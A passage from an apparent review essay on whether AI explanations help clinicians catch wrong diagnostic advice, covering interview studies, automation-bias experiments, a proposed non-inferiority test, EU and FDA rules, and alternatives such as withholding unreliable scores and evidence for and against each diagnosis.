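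The clinicians wanted to know which measurements had led to the warning, so that they could compare them with their own judgement. They also wanted to know what information the model lacked, such as part of the patient's history. They would accept a less accurate model if they understood why it performed badly. But whether they kept using it would depend on how often it proved right about their own patients.

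Participants in later studies also strongly wanted to know how certain a system's advice was. Wysocki and colleagues asked 23 health professionals about their expectations before showing them CORONET, the tool for patients with cancer and COVID-19. Twenty wanted to see which features had contributed to its advice, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain the advice was.

Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The interviewees mostly asked for information about the system as a whole. They wanted to know which patients the training data came from, so that clinicians could judge whether their own patients were similar. They also wanted specific warnings about misuse and clinically meaningful performance figures.

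Some clinicians are willing to do without explanations. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), or heart tracings. Most distrusted the current software, and one junior doctor recalled being "terrified" when it reported a heart attack that the doctor could not see on the tracing. But most said they would not need to know how a future system reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate, and an emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less".

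These clinicians were imagining a highly accurate system, though, and an explanation matters most for safety when the system is wrong.

### What is the explanation for?

Clinicians disagree partly because they want explanations for different purposes, and each purpose calls for its own test.

| Purpose | What the clinician needs to know | A test of whether the explanation works |
|---|---|---|
| Checking advice about one patient | Which findings support the advice, which contradict it and what the system ignored | Clinicians reject wrong advice more often and still accept right advice |
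| Learning when the system fails | For which patients it does badly, and why | Clinicians can predict its mistakes on new cases |
| Justifying a decision to a patient or colleague | The medical reasons for the decision and the system's part in it | The listener can say correctly what the decision rested on |
| Learning medicine | How the findings relate to the diagnosis | Clinicians later diagnose better without the system |

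An explanation that serves one purpose well may serve another badly. The clinicians in Toronto saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. For that, a physician needs the best medical reasons for the decision, but to check the system's advice she also needs the reasons against it. If the system wrongly tells her that the man with heart failure has pneumonia, a polished case for pneumonia will mainly help her convince a colleague of the wrong diagnosis.

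Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. One junior doctor similarly expected AI tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition.

Clinicians can also find it difficult to justify a decision to a patient. *Bridging the AI chasm in oncology* describes a platform on which clinicians tried out AI models for cancer imaging. Only 41% of 65 responses agreed with the statement "I can clearly explain the AI findings to patients." The British doctors disagreed about whether explanations would benefit patients. One thought patients would take "some comfort" in knowing that doctors understood the machines, while another had found that explaining things usually made patients more anxious.

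A senior nurse whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed thought that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do, because they are still learning. The British clinicians also thought coloured ECGs could be useful for teaching. But junior clinicians are the least able to recognise a bad explanation, and in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the inexperienced radiologists did worst when the advice was wrong. A teacher can choose cases with known answers, whereas junior staff on a ward would be learning from explanations that nobody yet knows to be correct.

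A trainee anaesthetist in the British study said that colouring part of the tracing shows that the system has detected it, and so "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". This is the danger, though the trainee apparently meant it as a point in the software's favour.

### Two minutes in the emergency department

Suppose the emergency physician has two minutes to decide whether to give antibiotics to the man with heart failure, and the system again displays "Pneumonia, 84%". One more line, such as "This estimate does not account for his heart failure", could help her. She could act on that at once, whereas reviewing four similar patients or ten weighted measurements would take up her two minutes.

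The clinicians in Toronto thought that seeing similar patients could help somewhat with diagnosis, but not under time pressure. Tonekaboni and colleagues add that a patient's age is not worth displaying, however much it influenced the model, if clinicians would do the same at any age. Clinicians may have less than two minutes for a decision. In the experiment with CORONET, the median time for a decision about a whole patient ranged from 38 to 84 seconds, depending on whether the professional saw an explanation and agreed with the tool.

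A radiologist reading the same X-ray has to describe the shadow, compare it with earlier images and suggest what it is. An outline on the image helps him because he has the training to judge what lies inside it. The line about heart failure would interest him too, but he couldn't use it to check whether the model had misclassified the edge of a rib as diseased lung. The emergency physician already knew there was a shadow, and might learn nothing more from the outline.

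Radiologists also differ in which explanations they want. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. Heatmaps appealed to 79% of the senior radiologists and 65% of the trainees. Standard radiological scores, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast findings, appealed to 86% of the senior radiologists and none of the trainees. That gap is so wide that it may partly reflect how the trainees understood the question. Counterfactual explanations were the least popular choice, at 33%.

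Bergomi and colleagues collected ratings from clinicians in Pavia, whose preferences differed by specialty. Specialists in infectious diseases preferred the SHAP ranking in 72% of their cases. Emergency physicians preferred it in 44% and the small decision tree in 36%, and one of them said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. One clinician from each specialty rated each case, and the two ratings agreed poorly.

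The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* extends the argument to several kinds of users. An endoscopist may need to see where a lesion is, a pathologist needs evidence from the tissue, and a patient needs a plain explanation of what the result means and whether it changes their options.

One response is to let users choose how much explanation they see. The intensive care staff in Australia wanted short explanations they could ignore, and *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of lung cancer staging, recommends letting users adjust the depth of explanations to the case. This is sensible design, but it makes safety harder to establish because a developer who offers three levels of detail has three explanations to test. Clinicians may also open the longest one mainly when they are unsure, which is when they are easiest to persuade.

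### Do clinicians know what would help them?

The professionals who tried CORONET had first said what they wanted and then received much of it, so their responses are a useful check on whether meeting such requests helps. The tool showed them the features that had contributed to its advice. For 13 of the 23, this made no difference to their understanding of when and why the tool went wrong, and for another four it made their understanding worse. With explanations, six found the tool more helpful for making safe decisions and six found it less helpful. Just over half found it more helpful when they were unsure what to do. They had most wanted the tool to state its uncertainty, but it did not, so the experiment cannot show whether that would have worked better.

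Clinicians' wishes can also seem to conflict. Of the 46 people in the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 42 called explainability necessary for trusting a model. Yet most also said that a model without explanations could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. Perhaps they would use a system without fully trusting it. Or they may have been more willing to call explanations necessary when the question didn't mention an alternative.

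The Australian interviews have a different limitation, in that they used only correct predictions. Rahman and colleagues showed participants two patients whose deterioration a model had predicted, and two explanation methods gave different accounts of each prediction. In one case, the first method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm first, and the second method left it out. Participants were not much troubled by such disagreements, provided that the prediction was right. But a clinician on a ward doesn't yet know whether the prediction is right, and she may be relying on the explanation to find out.

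Developers can go wrong by taking such wishes too literally. Ketabi and colleagues sensibly recommend measuring how explanations affect radiologists' performance. They also suggest adjusting models so that their heatmaps overlap as much as possible with the areas radiologists mark by hand. Radiologists may well prefer the result, but this adjustment optimises for plausibility and could remove the odd-looking heatmaps that signal a mistake.

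Clinicians are still the best source on how much time they have, which facts they can act on and what they already know about the patient. Developers need this information to design an explanation that clinicians will use, but they also need an experiment to find out whether the explanation improves decisions.

### What "the system shall explain its predictions" leaves open

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must achieve, for whom and by what test. Suppose a hospital's contract for a chest X-ray system states only that "the system shall explain its predictions". The developer could satisfy this with a heatmap, a list of measurements or a paragraph of text, whether or not it helped anyone. The sentence leaves at least six things open:

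- the user, who might be an emergency physician, a radiologist or a patient;
- the decision, such as whether to start antibiotics or how to word a report;
- the moment, before or after the clinician has formed her own view;
- the time available;
- the error to prevent, such as accepting a false alarm, rejecting a correct diagnosis or missing a disease that the system did not flag;
- the pass mark, including what the explanation has to be better than.

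Here is one way to fill the gaps for the emergency physician:

> Emergency physicians will have two minutes to judge whether a breathless patient has pneumonia, and will see the system's advice from the start. Physicians who also see its explanation shall accept wrong advice no more often, and correct advice no less often, than those who see the advice alone, within a margin of 5 percentage points for each. The developer shall demonstrate this in a randomised experiment in which each physician judges 24 cases, including eight that the system got wrong.

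A system can fail this requirement even if the measured increase in errors is small. Suppose physicians accept wrong advice in 40% of cases without the explanation and 41% with it. The developer passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below 5 percentage points, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. A small experiment will probably find no significant increase, which would favour the developer in an ordinary test for harm, but here it counts against the developer because its confidence interval will be too wide.

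The number of decisions needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × *a*(1 − *a*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *m*²,

where *a* is how often physicians accept wrong advice and *m* is the margin. The figure 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence interval. The figure 0.84 gives a harmless explanation an 80% chance of passing. With *a* at 40% and a margin of 5 points, each group has to make about 1,500 decisions about wrong advice. At eight per physician, that is 188 physicians.

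The true number would be higher, because decisions by the same physician tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1.7, to about 320 physicians in each group. With a margin of 10 points, 80 in each group would be enough.

The cases have to include a much higher proportion of errors than the system normally makes. If it is 90% accurate, a physician would have to judge 80 ordinary cases to see about eight errors. The extra errors may make physicians warier than they would be at work, but because both groups see the same cases, this should distort the comparison between them less than it distorts each group's rates. The errors and their explanations should also come from the system itself, since invented ones may be easier or harder to recognise.

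### Passing and failing

Some experiments already described would have passed a test like this and others would have failed, although they measured accuracy instead of acceptance. When the advice was biased, the heatmaps in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues lowered clinicians' accuracy by at most 2.7 points, according to the confidence interval, so they would have passed if the allowed margin were 5 points. The written explanations that Xu and colleagues gave to lay people would have failed, because the interval extended to a loss of 9.3 points, and so would the explanations tested in Wuhan, where it extended to 8.6 points.

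Jabbour's heatmaps would pass even though they failed to protect clinicians, because the requirement only rules out added harm. An explanation that everyone ignored would also pass. A hospital that is counting on explanations to help catch errors needs a stricter requirement, such as a reduction of at least 10 points in acceptance of wrong advice. Nothing in Jabbour's results suggests that the heatmaps could have met that requirement.

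The condition about correct advice matters too, because all the harm from the overlay at Moorfields came from cases in which the AI was right. A requirement that covered only over-reliance would have missed that harm.

It would also miss errors in which the system fails to raise an alert. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. Its example is a system that finds 95% of lung nodules. A hospital can make radiologists record their own opinion before they see what the system has flagged, but the system shows no flag for the nodules it misses. Karraz and Shahin have not tested the idea, though it is consistent with Skitka's finding that students missed many events that their aid failed to announce. If explanations shown with alerts increase clinicians' trust in the system generally,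 they could make its missed cases more dangerous. A developer could check this by including cases the system misses in the test set.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also calls for studies that compare a prediction alone with a prediction plus an explanation. It proposes a third condition that adds the system's uncertainty, which clinicians say they want. A group without AI would also be useful.

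The obvious objection is that the experiment is expensive. Few developers will recruit 640 physicians every time they change a heatmap, and a strict rule might lead them to drop explanations that help. They could limit the expense by accepting a wider margin where mistakes are easy to correct, and by repeating the experiment only after substantial changes to the model or its explanations. A developer who doesn't claim that the explanations prevent errors might reasonably have less to prove, as long as the hospital knows that the developer makes no such claim.

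### European law

The EU's AI Act does not match the description by Bergomi and colleagues, who state that it will require any AI system in clinical practice to give users explanations of its reasoning. They cite an article from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final Act. They are among many writers who believe that European law already settles what is required of an explanation.

The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most diagnostic software because it needs outside approval as a medical device. Under Article 13, developers must make these systems transparent enough for hospitals and other organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article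 does not specifically require a heatmap or any other explanation beside each prediction, nor does it require evidence that explanations improve decisions. Lawyers may still disagree about how much explanation an opaque model needs before a hospital can interpret its output.

Article 14, on human oversight, explicitly mentions automation bias. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. But awareness is a weak safeguard, since nearly all of Skitka's students made errors by following their aid even though they knew it could fail.

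Article 9 comes closer than any other article to requiring evidence, though people rarely cite it in debates about explanations. It requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance. It does not require them to measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice, but a developer could choose to do so, and the non-inferiority test above would fit the article well.

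None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses.

Article 86 creates a right to an explanation for people who believe that a decision based on a system on that list has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes software that classifies emergency calls or sorts emergency patients by urgency, so it would probably cover a system like the one in Copenhagen. It generally would not cover an ordinary chest X-ray model, because that counts as high-risk by the separate route for medical devices.

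Even where the right applies, the hospital or emergency service gives the patient the explanation after the decision, so it may help the patient challenge a mistake but can't help the physician avoid it. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the model calculated its output.

### The American test and the joint principles

In the United States, an explanation can help exempt decision-support software from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 does not count some of this software as a medical device. One condition is that the developer intends clinicians to be able to "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

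Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, however good its explanations are, so it is irrelevant to most of the heatmaps in these experiments. The exemption might cover a system that recommends antidepressants from a patient's history, like the one Jacobs and colleagues simulated. In their experiment, prescribers who saw a list of influential features beside wrong advice did no better than those who saw the advice alone, and possibly worse, even though such a list could look like a basis for independent review.

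In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA recommended that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, and warned that automation bias is a particular danger when clinicians have little time. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the condition about independent review is part of the statute, which guidance cannot change. The statute does not require experimental evidence that clinicians actually carry out such a review, or that it helps them.

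For software that counts as a medical device, the FDA reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness. For some image-reading software, this includes studies of how well clinicians read images with and without it. A study that compares only these two conditions measures the combined effect of the software's advice and explanations. A good model could therefore pass even if its explanations made every result slightly worse than its advice alone would have.

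In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage developers to consider who needs information, for what purpose and at what point in their work. Specifying these would supply several details missing from the requirement "the system shall explain its predictions". The information should include the model's logic when available. The principles are not binding and do not set a minimum standard that explanations must meet.

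In earlier principles, published in 2021, the same agencies asked developers to focus on how well the human and the AI perform together, not on the model alone. A developer who followed that advice fully would have to test the display on clinicians, but would not necessarily have to test the explanation separately. The UK has no general AI law like the EU's, so developers there mainly have to satisfy ordinary medical device rules, which concern the safety and performance of the whole device.

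### The case for transparency

Regulators mostly ask for information about the system as a whole: what it is for, which patients it suits, how accurate it is and where it fails. They argue that this information helps users choose the right system, notice when its performance declines and identify groups of patients for whom it works badly. Clinicians in Toronto and the Netherlands asked for much the same things. The experiments on explanations of individual predictions, such as heatmaps, did not test this kind of transparency, so they are not evidence against it.

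Mingels and colleagues describe a mistake that such information might prevent. INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool, estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed treatment. Other researchers used it to guide the choice of first treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations. A prominent statement that the tool was only for patients who had finished treatment would have been more useful than a list of the measurements that influenced each estimate, which could have looked sensible.

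Transparency can also reveal unfairness, although explanations of single predictions may do little to reveal it. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 86% of the senior radiologists worried about bias in a model's data or training, but only half thought an explainable model would be better at revealing it, and the other half were unsure. A hospital can check for such bias more directly by comparing the system's accuracy across groups of patients.

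Experiments on accuracy can't settle what patients should be told. A patient whom a hospital sends home on an AI system's advice may be entitled to know what part the system played, even if telling her improves nobody's decisions. This is a good reason for hospitals to keep records and answer questions afterwards, even if they show explanations to clinicians only selectively, as Khanna and colleagues suggest. But it doesn't justify showing a physician a persuasive explanation while she is still deciding.

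## Would different explanations do less harm?

Explanations helped the medical students in Wuhan when GPT-4o was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so one proposal is to show explanations only where they are likely to help. Khanna and colleagues compared three policies with a hypothetical system that explains every correct recommendation and no incorrect ones. They estimated that explaining every recommendation would achieve 52% of that system's value, explaining only those in which the model's confidence was above 85% would achieve 70%, and explaining only to the less able half of the students would achieve 75%.

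Khanna and colleagues calculated these figures from the original experiment, and no student worked under a selective policy. For each policy, they took the cases it would explain and averaged the gain when the AI was right with the loss when it was wrong, weighted by how often each occurred. The confident recommendations, for example, were right 74.4% of the time. Explaining them raised students' accuracy by 6.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 when the AI was wrong, an average gain of 4.4 points.

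The paper's comparison is wrong because it ignores the cases that a selective policy leaves unexplained. The confidence rule would explain only 52% of cases, so its gain averaged over all cases is about 2.3 points. The paper's benchmark of 6.3 points is also too high. That is the gain from explaining correct advice, but only 73% of the advice was correct, so perfect selection would gain 4.6 points over all cases.

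| Policy | Gain in explained cases | Cases explained | Gain over all cases | Share of benchmark, as published | Share of benchmark, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain everything | 3.3 points | 100% | 3.3 points | 52% | About 70% |
| Explain confident advice | 4.4 points | 52% | 2.3 points | 70% | About 50% |
| Explain to less able users | 4.7 points | 50% | 2.4 points | 75% | About 50% |

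With these corrections, explaining everything is the best of the three policies, because the explanations that the other two would hide also added about 2 points on average. The paper's dollar values are also wrong. Under its own formula, a 3.3-point gain on 500 million diagnoses, at $11,000 per error, comes to about $180 billion a year, not $1.82 billion.

Showing explanations only in selected cases might still work with a better way of choosing the cases. GPT-4o's confidence was nearly useless for this, since its confident recommendations were right only one percentage point more often than its recommendations overall. For these students, the benefits and harms of explanations balanced when the AI was right about 44% of the time, so explanations would do net harm only in a group of cases that the AI usually got wrong. A hospital that could identify such a group would do better to hide the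 AI's advice as well as the explanations.

Selection would also change how clinicians interpret an explanation. If explanations appear only beside confident advice, clinicians would take a missing one as a sign of low confidence, which could be a useful warning. But they would also take a visible one as a sign of approval, so a confident mistake may persuade them even more than it did in Wuhan. The calculation assumes that neither effect occurs.

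Khanna and colleagues think the EU's AI Act obstructs selective explanation. The conflict is probably smaller than they suggest, because Article 13 requires output that users can interpret, not an explanation beside every prediction. A hospital could keep the explanations on record and let clinicians open them on request. Selecting by clinicians' competence raises a different problem, because the hospital would have to track how often each clinician is right.

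### Reasons matched to the doctor's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested a different kind of selection on doctors, who sometimes received wrong advice. Each doctor diagnosed 30 invented patients from their symptoms, choosing among four conditions. The doctors gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the right diagnosis, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right 71% of the time, and the doctors were right 74% of the time on their own.

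Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. The researchers therefore tried showing a few sentences supporting the AI's diagnosis whenever a doctor's trust fell below 5, and one or two reasons it might be wrong whenever trust rose above 8. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of text.

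Each version of the experiment had 20 doctors, and lay people answered science questions under the same arrangements. Across both groups, supporting reasons reduced how often people rejected right advice when their trust was low by 13% to 31%. Reasons against the diagnosis reduced how often they accepted wrong advice when their trust was high by 10% to 23%. However, doctors who saw supporting reasons with every case were less accurate than doctors who saw no reasons.

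This is the best evidence for selective explanation, but it depends on doctors rating their trust in every case, just after learning the right answer. Few clinicians get such prompt feedback, and the researchers could not reliably infer trust from behaviour alone. The comparisons at high and low trust are also not fully randomised, because earlier explanations may have affected which doctors later reported high or low trust.

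### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which shows clinicians the evidence for and against each diagnosis they choose to examine. The software may rule out unlikely diagnoses, but it does not necessarily recommend one. Miller wants clinicians to rely on the evidence instead of on a recommendation.

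Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put this into practice with a measure called weight of evidence. In its usual form, the weight that a finding gives to a disease is

weight = log [P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)],

where P(finding | disease) is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding. A positive weight favours the disease and a negative one counts against it. Suppose that 60% of breathless patients with pneumonia have a raised temperature, compared with 20% of those without it. The weight is log 3, or about +1.1. If 15% of those with pneumonia have swollen ankles, compared with 45% of those without it, the weight is −1.1. (These percentages are invented.)

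For the man with heart failure, the two findings would cancel out. A paragraph written to defend "Pneumonia, 84%" would probably mention his raised temperature and leave out his swollen ankles.

In the experiments by Le and colleagues, people who received evidence in this form made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation, but they also rejected slightly more good advice. However, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which evidence for and against did not improve decisions. Participants who received evidence from the AI took longer, and many engaged with it only superficially. The paper recommends experiments in specific fields with more realistic stakes. Medicine is an obvious choice.

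Clinicians seem to like AI that gives them evidence to weigh. In interviews for *Designing for Complementarity* (2024), they were enthusiastic about seeing counterexamples instead of a direct recommendation, and wanted one example for each of five possible diagnoses. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool that shows positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a real system that recommends treatments, and the clinicians who found it most useful treated its recommendation as one more piece of evidence alongside their own assessment. However, the ratings in Pavia showed that enthusiasm is a poor predictor of performance.

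The experiment closest to a clinical test is by Srinivasan and Thomason. Doctors with high trust in the AI did better after reading reasons against its diagnosis. But they still received a recommendation, and the reasons against it helped less when they appeared in every case.

More evidence also takes more time to read. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI demands more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Five diagnoses with evidence for and against each make ten lists, too many for an emergency physician with two minutes. She might have time to review the two most likely diagnoses. Even then, inaccurate evidence could mislead her, as it did the optometrists at Moorfields.

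### Material that is quick to check

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when the explanation made checking the answer much faster than solving the maze alone. A medical equivalent might be to show the man's X-ray from an earlier admission for heart failure beside today's. If the same shadow appeared then and cleared once he had lost the excess fluid, the physician could doubt the pneumonia diagnosis within seconds. This comparison would be useful even if it were unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

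Marks on an image are also quick to check, but the evidence on them conflicts. They gave some protection from wrong advice in the Milan study and did harm in the Moorfields study. They probably work best when the software puts them in the right place and the clinician can judge what lies inside them.

Showing similar cases as an explanation favors the AI's suggestion if all the cases share the suggested diagnosis. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, such images did not appear to protect lay people from wrong advice. The clinicians interviewed for *Designing for Complementarity* wanted to see the closest match for each plausible diagnosis, which would at least let a physician compare the matches.

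Published sources are harder to check than images because somebody has to read them. The experiment with CORA left open whether citations make wrong answers more persuasive. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers from a language model when it listed sources. Participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, so a source's reputable name may have influenced them more than its content. The experimenters had picked sources with accurate information. With worse sources, the same habit would lead people to trust wrong answers.

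Participants in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, who were not clinicians, overwhelmingly named the two documents behind each verdict as the most useful information, whether the verdict was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its written explanations, while those who trusted it less used the documents. The people most at risk of accepting a wrong answer may therefore be the least likely to check the evidence.

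Everyone in that experiment could open the documents, so it does not show how much the documents improved decisions. But participants used them less when a written explanation was available. That is a reason to try showing evidence without a written interpretation.

### Stating uncertainty or withholding advice

Clinicians often ask how certain a system is. Seeing stated probabilities gave the students in Wuhan some protection from wrong advice, but adding an explanation removed much of that protection. Warren and colleagues tried explaining the uncertainty, for example by pointing to passages in the two documents that contradicted each other. A medical system could similarly report that the X-ray suggests pneumonia but the blood results do not.

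A more drastic response is to withhold unreliable advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. As in the team's earlier *JAMA* trial, the patients had acute respiratory failure. Each clinician decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The AI scored each diagnosis separately, without an explanation.

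The clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Three of those six had at least one score that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong. One randomly chosen group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones. The table shows treatment decisions about the conditions with potentially harmful scores.

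| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have read a missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other diagnoses. If a patient had both heart failure and pneumonia, for instance, a high score for heart failure might have made the physician stop looking. A missed infection can be more dangerous than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, so the gain in accuracy may exaggerate the benefit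 to patients.

That gain is uncertain. Jabbour and colleagues statistically compared each group with unaided decisions, but did not report a test of 55% against 50%. They also tested a nearly ideal system, which used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong score. Only about 11% of the scores it withheld were right. A real system would have to estimate which scores were wrong, so it would let some wrong ones through and withhold more right ones.

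Experience with decision-support software may reduce the problem. Among the 78 clinicians who had used it before, accuracy recovered fully when the system withheld its wrong scores, and the rate of missed treatments was 2 points above the unaided rate, compared with 13 points for the other 181. The researchers did not test this difference for significance. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so their experience may not explain it.

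A system could also measure how much a patient's image or test results differ from its training data, and display a warning when the difference passes some threshold. This might have helped at Stanford, where one of the X-ray models tested by Chapagai and colleagues missed nearly all the fluid it was meant to detect. But models can be right about unusual patients, and they also make mistakes about ordinary ones. An elderly man with heart failure and a slight temperature would probably not trigger a warning, even if the model were wrong about him. None of the experiments described here tested such warnings on clinicians, who might misread them as they misread the withheld scores.

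### What would have changed the advice?

A counterfactual explanation might show the physician that the advice would switch from pneumonia to heart failure at a temperature of 37.0 °C, less than one degree from the patient's. She may reasonably decide that so small a difference does not justify the diagnosis. A list that ranks temperature second would not show her how small the difference is.

Lee and Chew (2023) tested counterfactuals with seven therapists and ten lay people, who assessed the movements of stroke patients. Both groups relied too much on the AI when it was wrong, but over-reliance was 21% lower with counterfactuals than with explanations that highlighted influential features. This result is promising, particularly because the experiment included clinicians and wrong advice. But the experiment was very small, and the 21% figure compares two kinds of explanation, so it does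 not show that counterfactuals are safer than advice alone.

Results from outside medicine are less encouraging. *ACTER* (2024) showed people car crashes involving an AI driver, with either counterfactuals or a simpler explanation. People found the counterfactuals more useful and more detailed, but were no better at identifying and correcting the failures. The paper also cites earlier work in which counterfactuals increased false confidence.

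*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares counterfactuals that name a single value with ones that give a range, such as any temperature below 37.2 °C. Only the ranges significantly increased reliance on the AI compared with no explanation. Greater reliance helps when the AI's advice is right, but it can also lead people to follow wrong advice.

Counterfactuals also take effort to understand, as *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022) points out in a study of symptom-checking apps. A physician has to imagine a slightly different patient and judge whether the change should matter. Usually many changes would reverse the same advice, and the one the software shows may not reveal the mistake.

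### Replacing explanation with verification

In a February 2026 position paper, Afroogh and colleagues argue that the goal should be to have experts verify a system's output against medical knowledge and real outcomes, not to improve its explanations. They point out that patients take prescribed drugs without understanding the chemistry because they trust the doctor and pharmacist, and that we certify doctors without knowing exactly how they think. For AI, they propose standard tests in each field, expert review panels, certificates that record how a system performed, and audits of its accuracy in different settings.

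They discuss keeping the explanations and having experts check them as a compromise, but warn that a doctor may then approve a false account of the model. They call the result "expert-endorsed misinformation". Extra interaction could also add layers of interpretation.

Supporters of human-centred explainable AI think explanations have failed because developers designed them around algorithms and neglected the people and organisations using them. They propose studying what those people need. Afroogh and colleagues accept that this could help map the problem but doubt that it could solve it, because they think the contradiction lies in explanation itself.

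Their argument is strongest against explanations meant to show how a model reached its answer. It is weak against an old X-ray or a passage from a guideline, since neither is meant to describe the model. They list evaluative AI among the approaches they favour, while Miller presents it as a new form of explainable AI, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

Verification also doesn't solve the physician's immediate problem, because she can't learn from a certificate, or any other validation result, whether the system is right about the man in front of her. If an expert must verify each recommendation, she is that expert, and she needs something to check it against. Afroogh and colleagues concede that expert review could be slow, biased or open to capture by powerful interests. They give good reason to test systems thoroughly before hospitals use them, but they offer no experiment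 in which clinicians did better with verification than with explanations.

The table ranks the proposals by how well researchers have tested them, which is not the same as how well they worked.

| Proposal | Main evidence | Clinicians tested | Wrong advice included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding unreliable advice | Jabbour and colleagues, randomised | 259 | Yes | Fewer unneeded treatments, no reduction in missed ones |
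| Similar cases | Xu and colleagues, randomised | 153 physicians, besides 623 lay people | Yes | No sign of protection for lay people; physicians' results inconclusive |
| Marked findings | Carmichael and colleagues; Pesapane and colleagues | 30 optometrists; 6 radiologists | Yes | Harm in one study, protection in the other |
| Reasons matched to trust | Srinivasan and Thomason, randomised | 20 doctors in each version | Yes | Better reliance, but doctors had to report their trust |
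| Counterfactuals | Lee and Chew | 7 therapists, besides 10 lay people | Yes | Less over-reliance than with highlighted features |
| Retrieved literature | Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | Yes | Effect of sources unknown, since everyone saw them |
| Evidence for and against | Le and colleagues; *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* | Interviews only | Yes, in Le and colleagues | Conflicting results |
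| Selection by confidence or competence | Khanna and colleagues, calculation | None; data from 257 medical students | Yes | Worse than explaining everything, once corrected |
| Warnings about unfamiliar patients | No experiment described here | None | No | Unknown |
| Verification in place of explanation | Afroogh and colleagues, argument | None | No | Unknown |

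## Would a different order of work or better training do less harm?

A hospital that buys a decision-support system usually can't redesign its explanations, but it can decide when clinicians see them and how to prepare its staff. The emergency physician already suspects heart failure when she opens the X-ray. If she has to record that diagnosis before the screen shows "Pneumonia, 84%", she can compare the advice with her own judgment and will notice if it changes her mind. The hospital could also teach her what kinds of mistakes these systems make. Both ideas are sensible, but there is less evidence for them than their supporters suggest.

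### Deciding before or after the advice

In the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, half of the participants answered alone and then again with the AI's advice (human-first). The other half answered with the advice on the screen, then reconsidered after it disappeared (AI-first). The two groups' final accuracy differed by 0.5 percentage points among lay people and 2.0 among primary care physicians, and neither difference was significant. The confidence interval for the physicians' difference was 14 points wide, so the order could still change their accuracy by several points.

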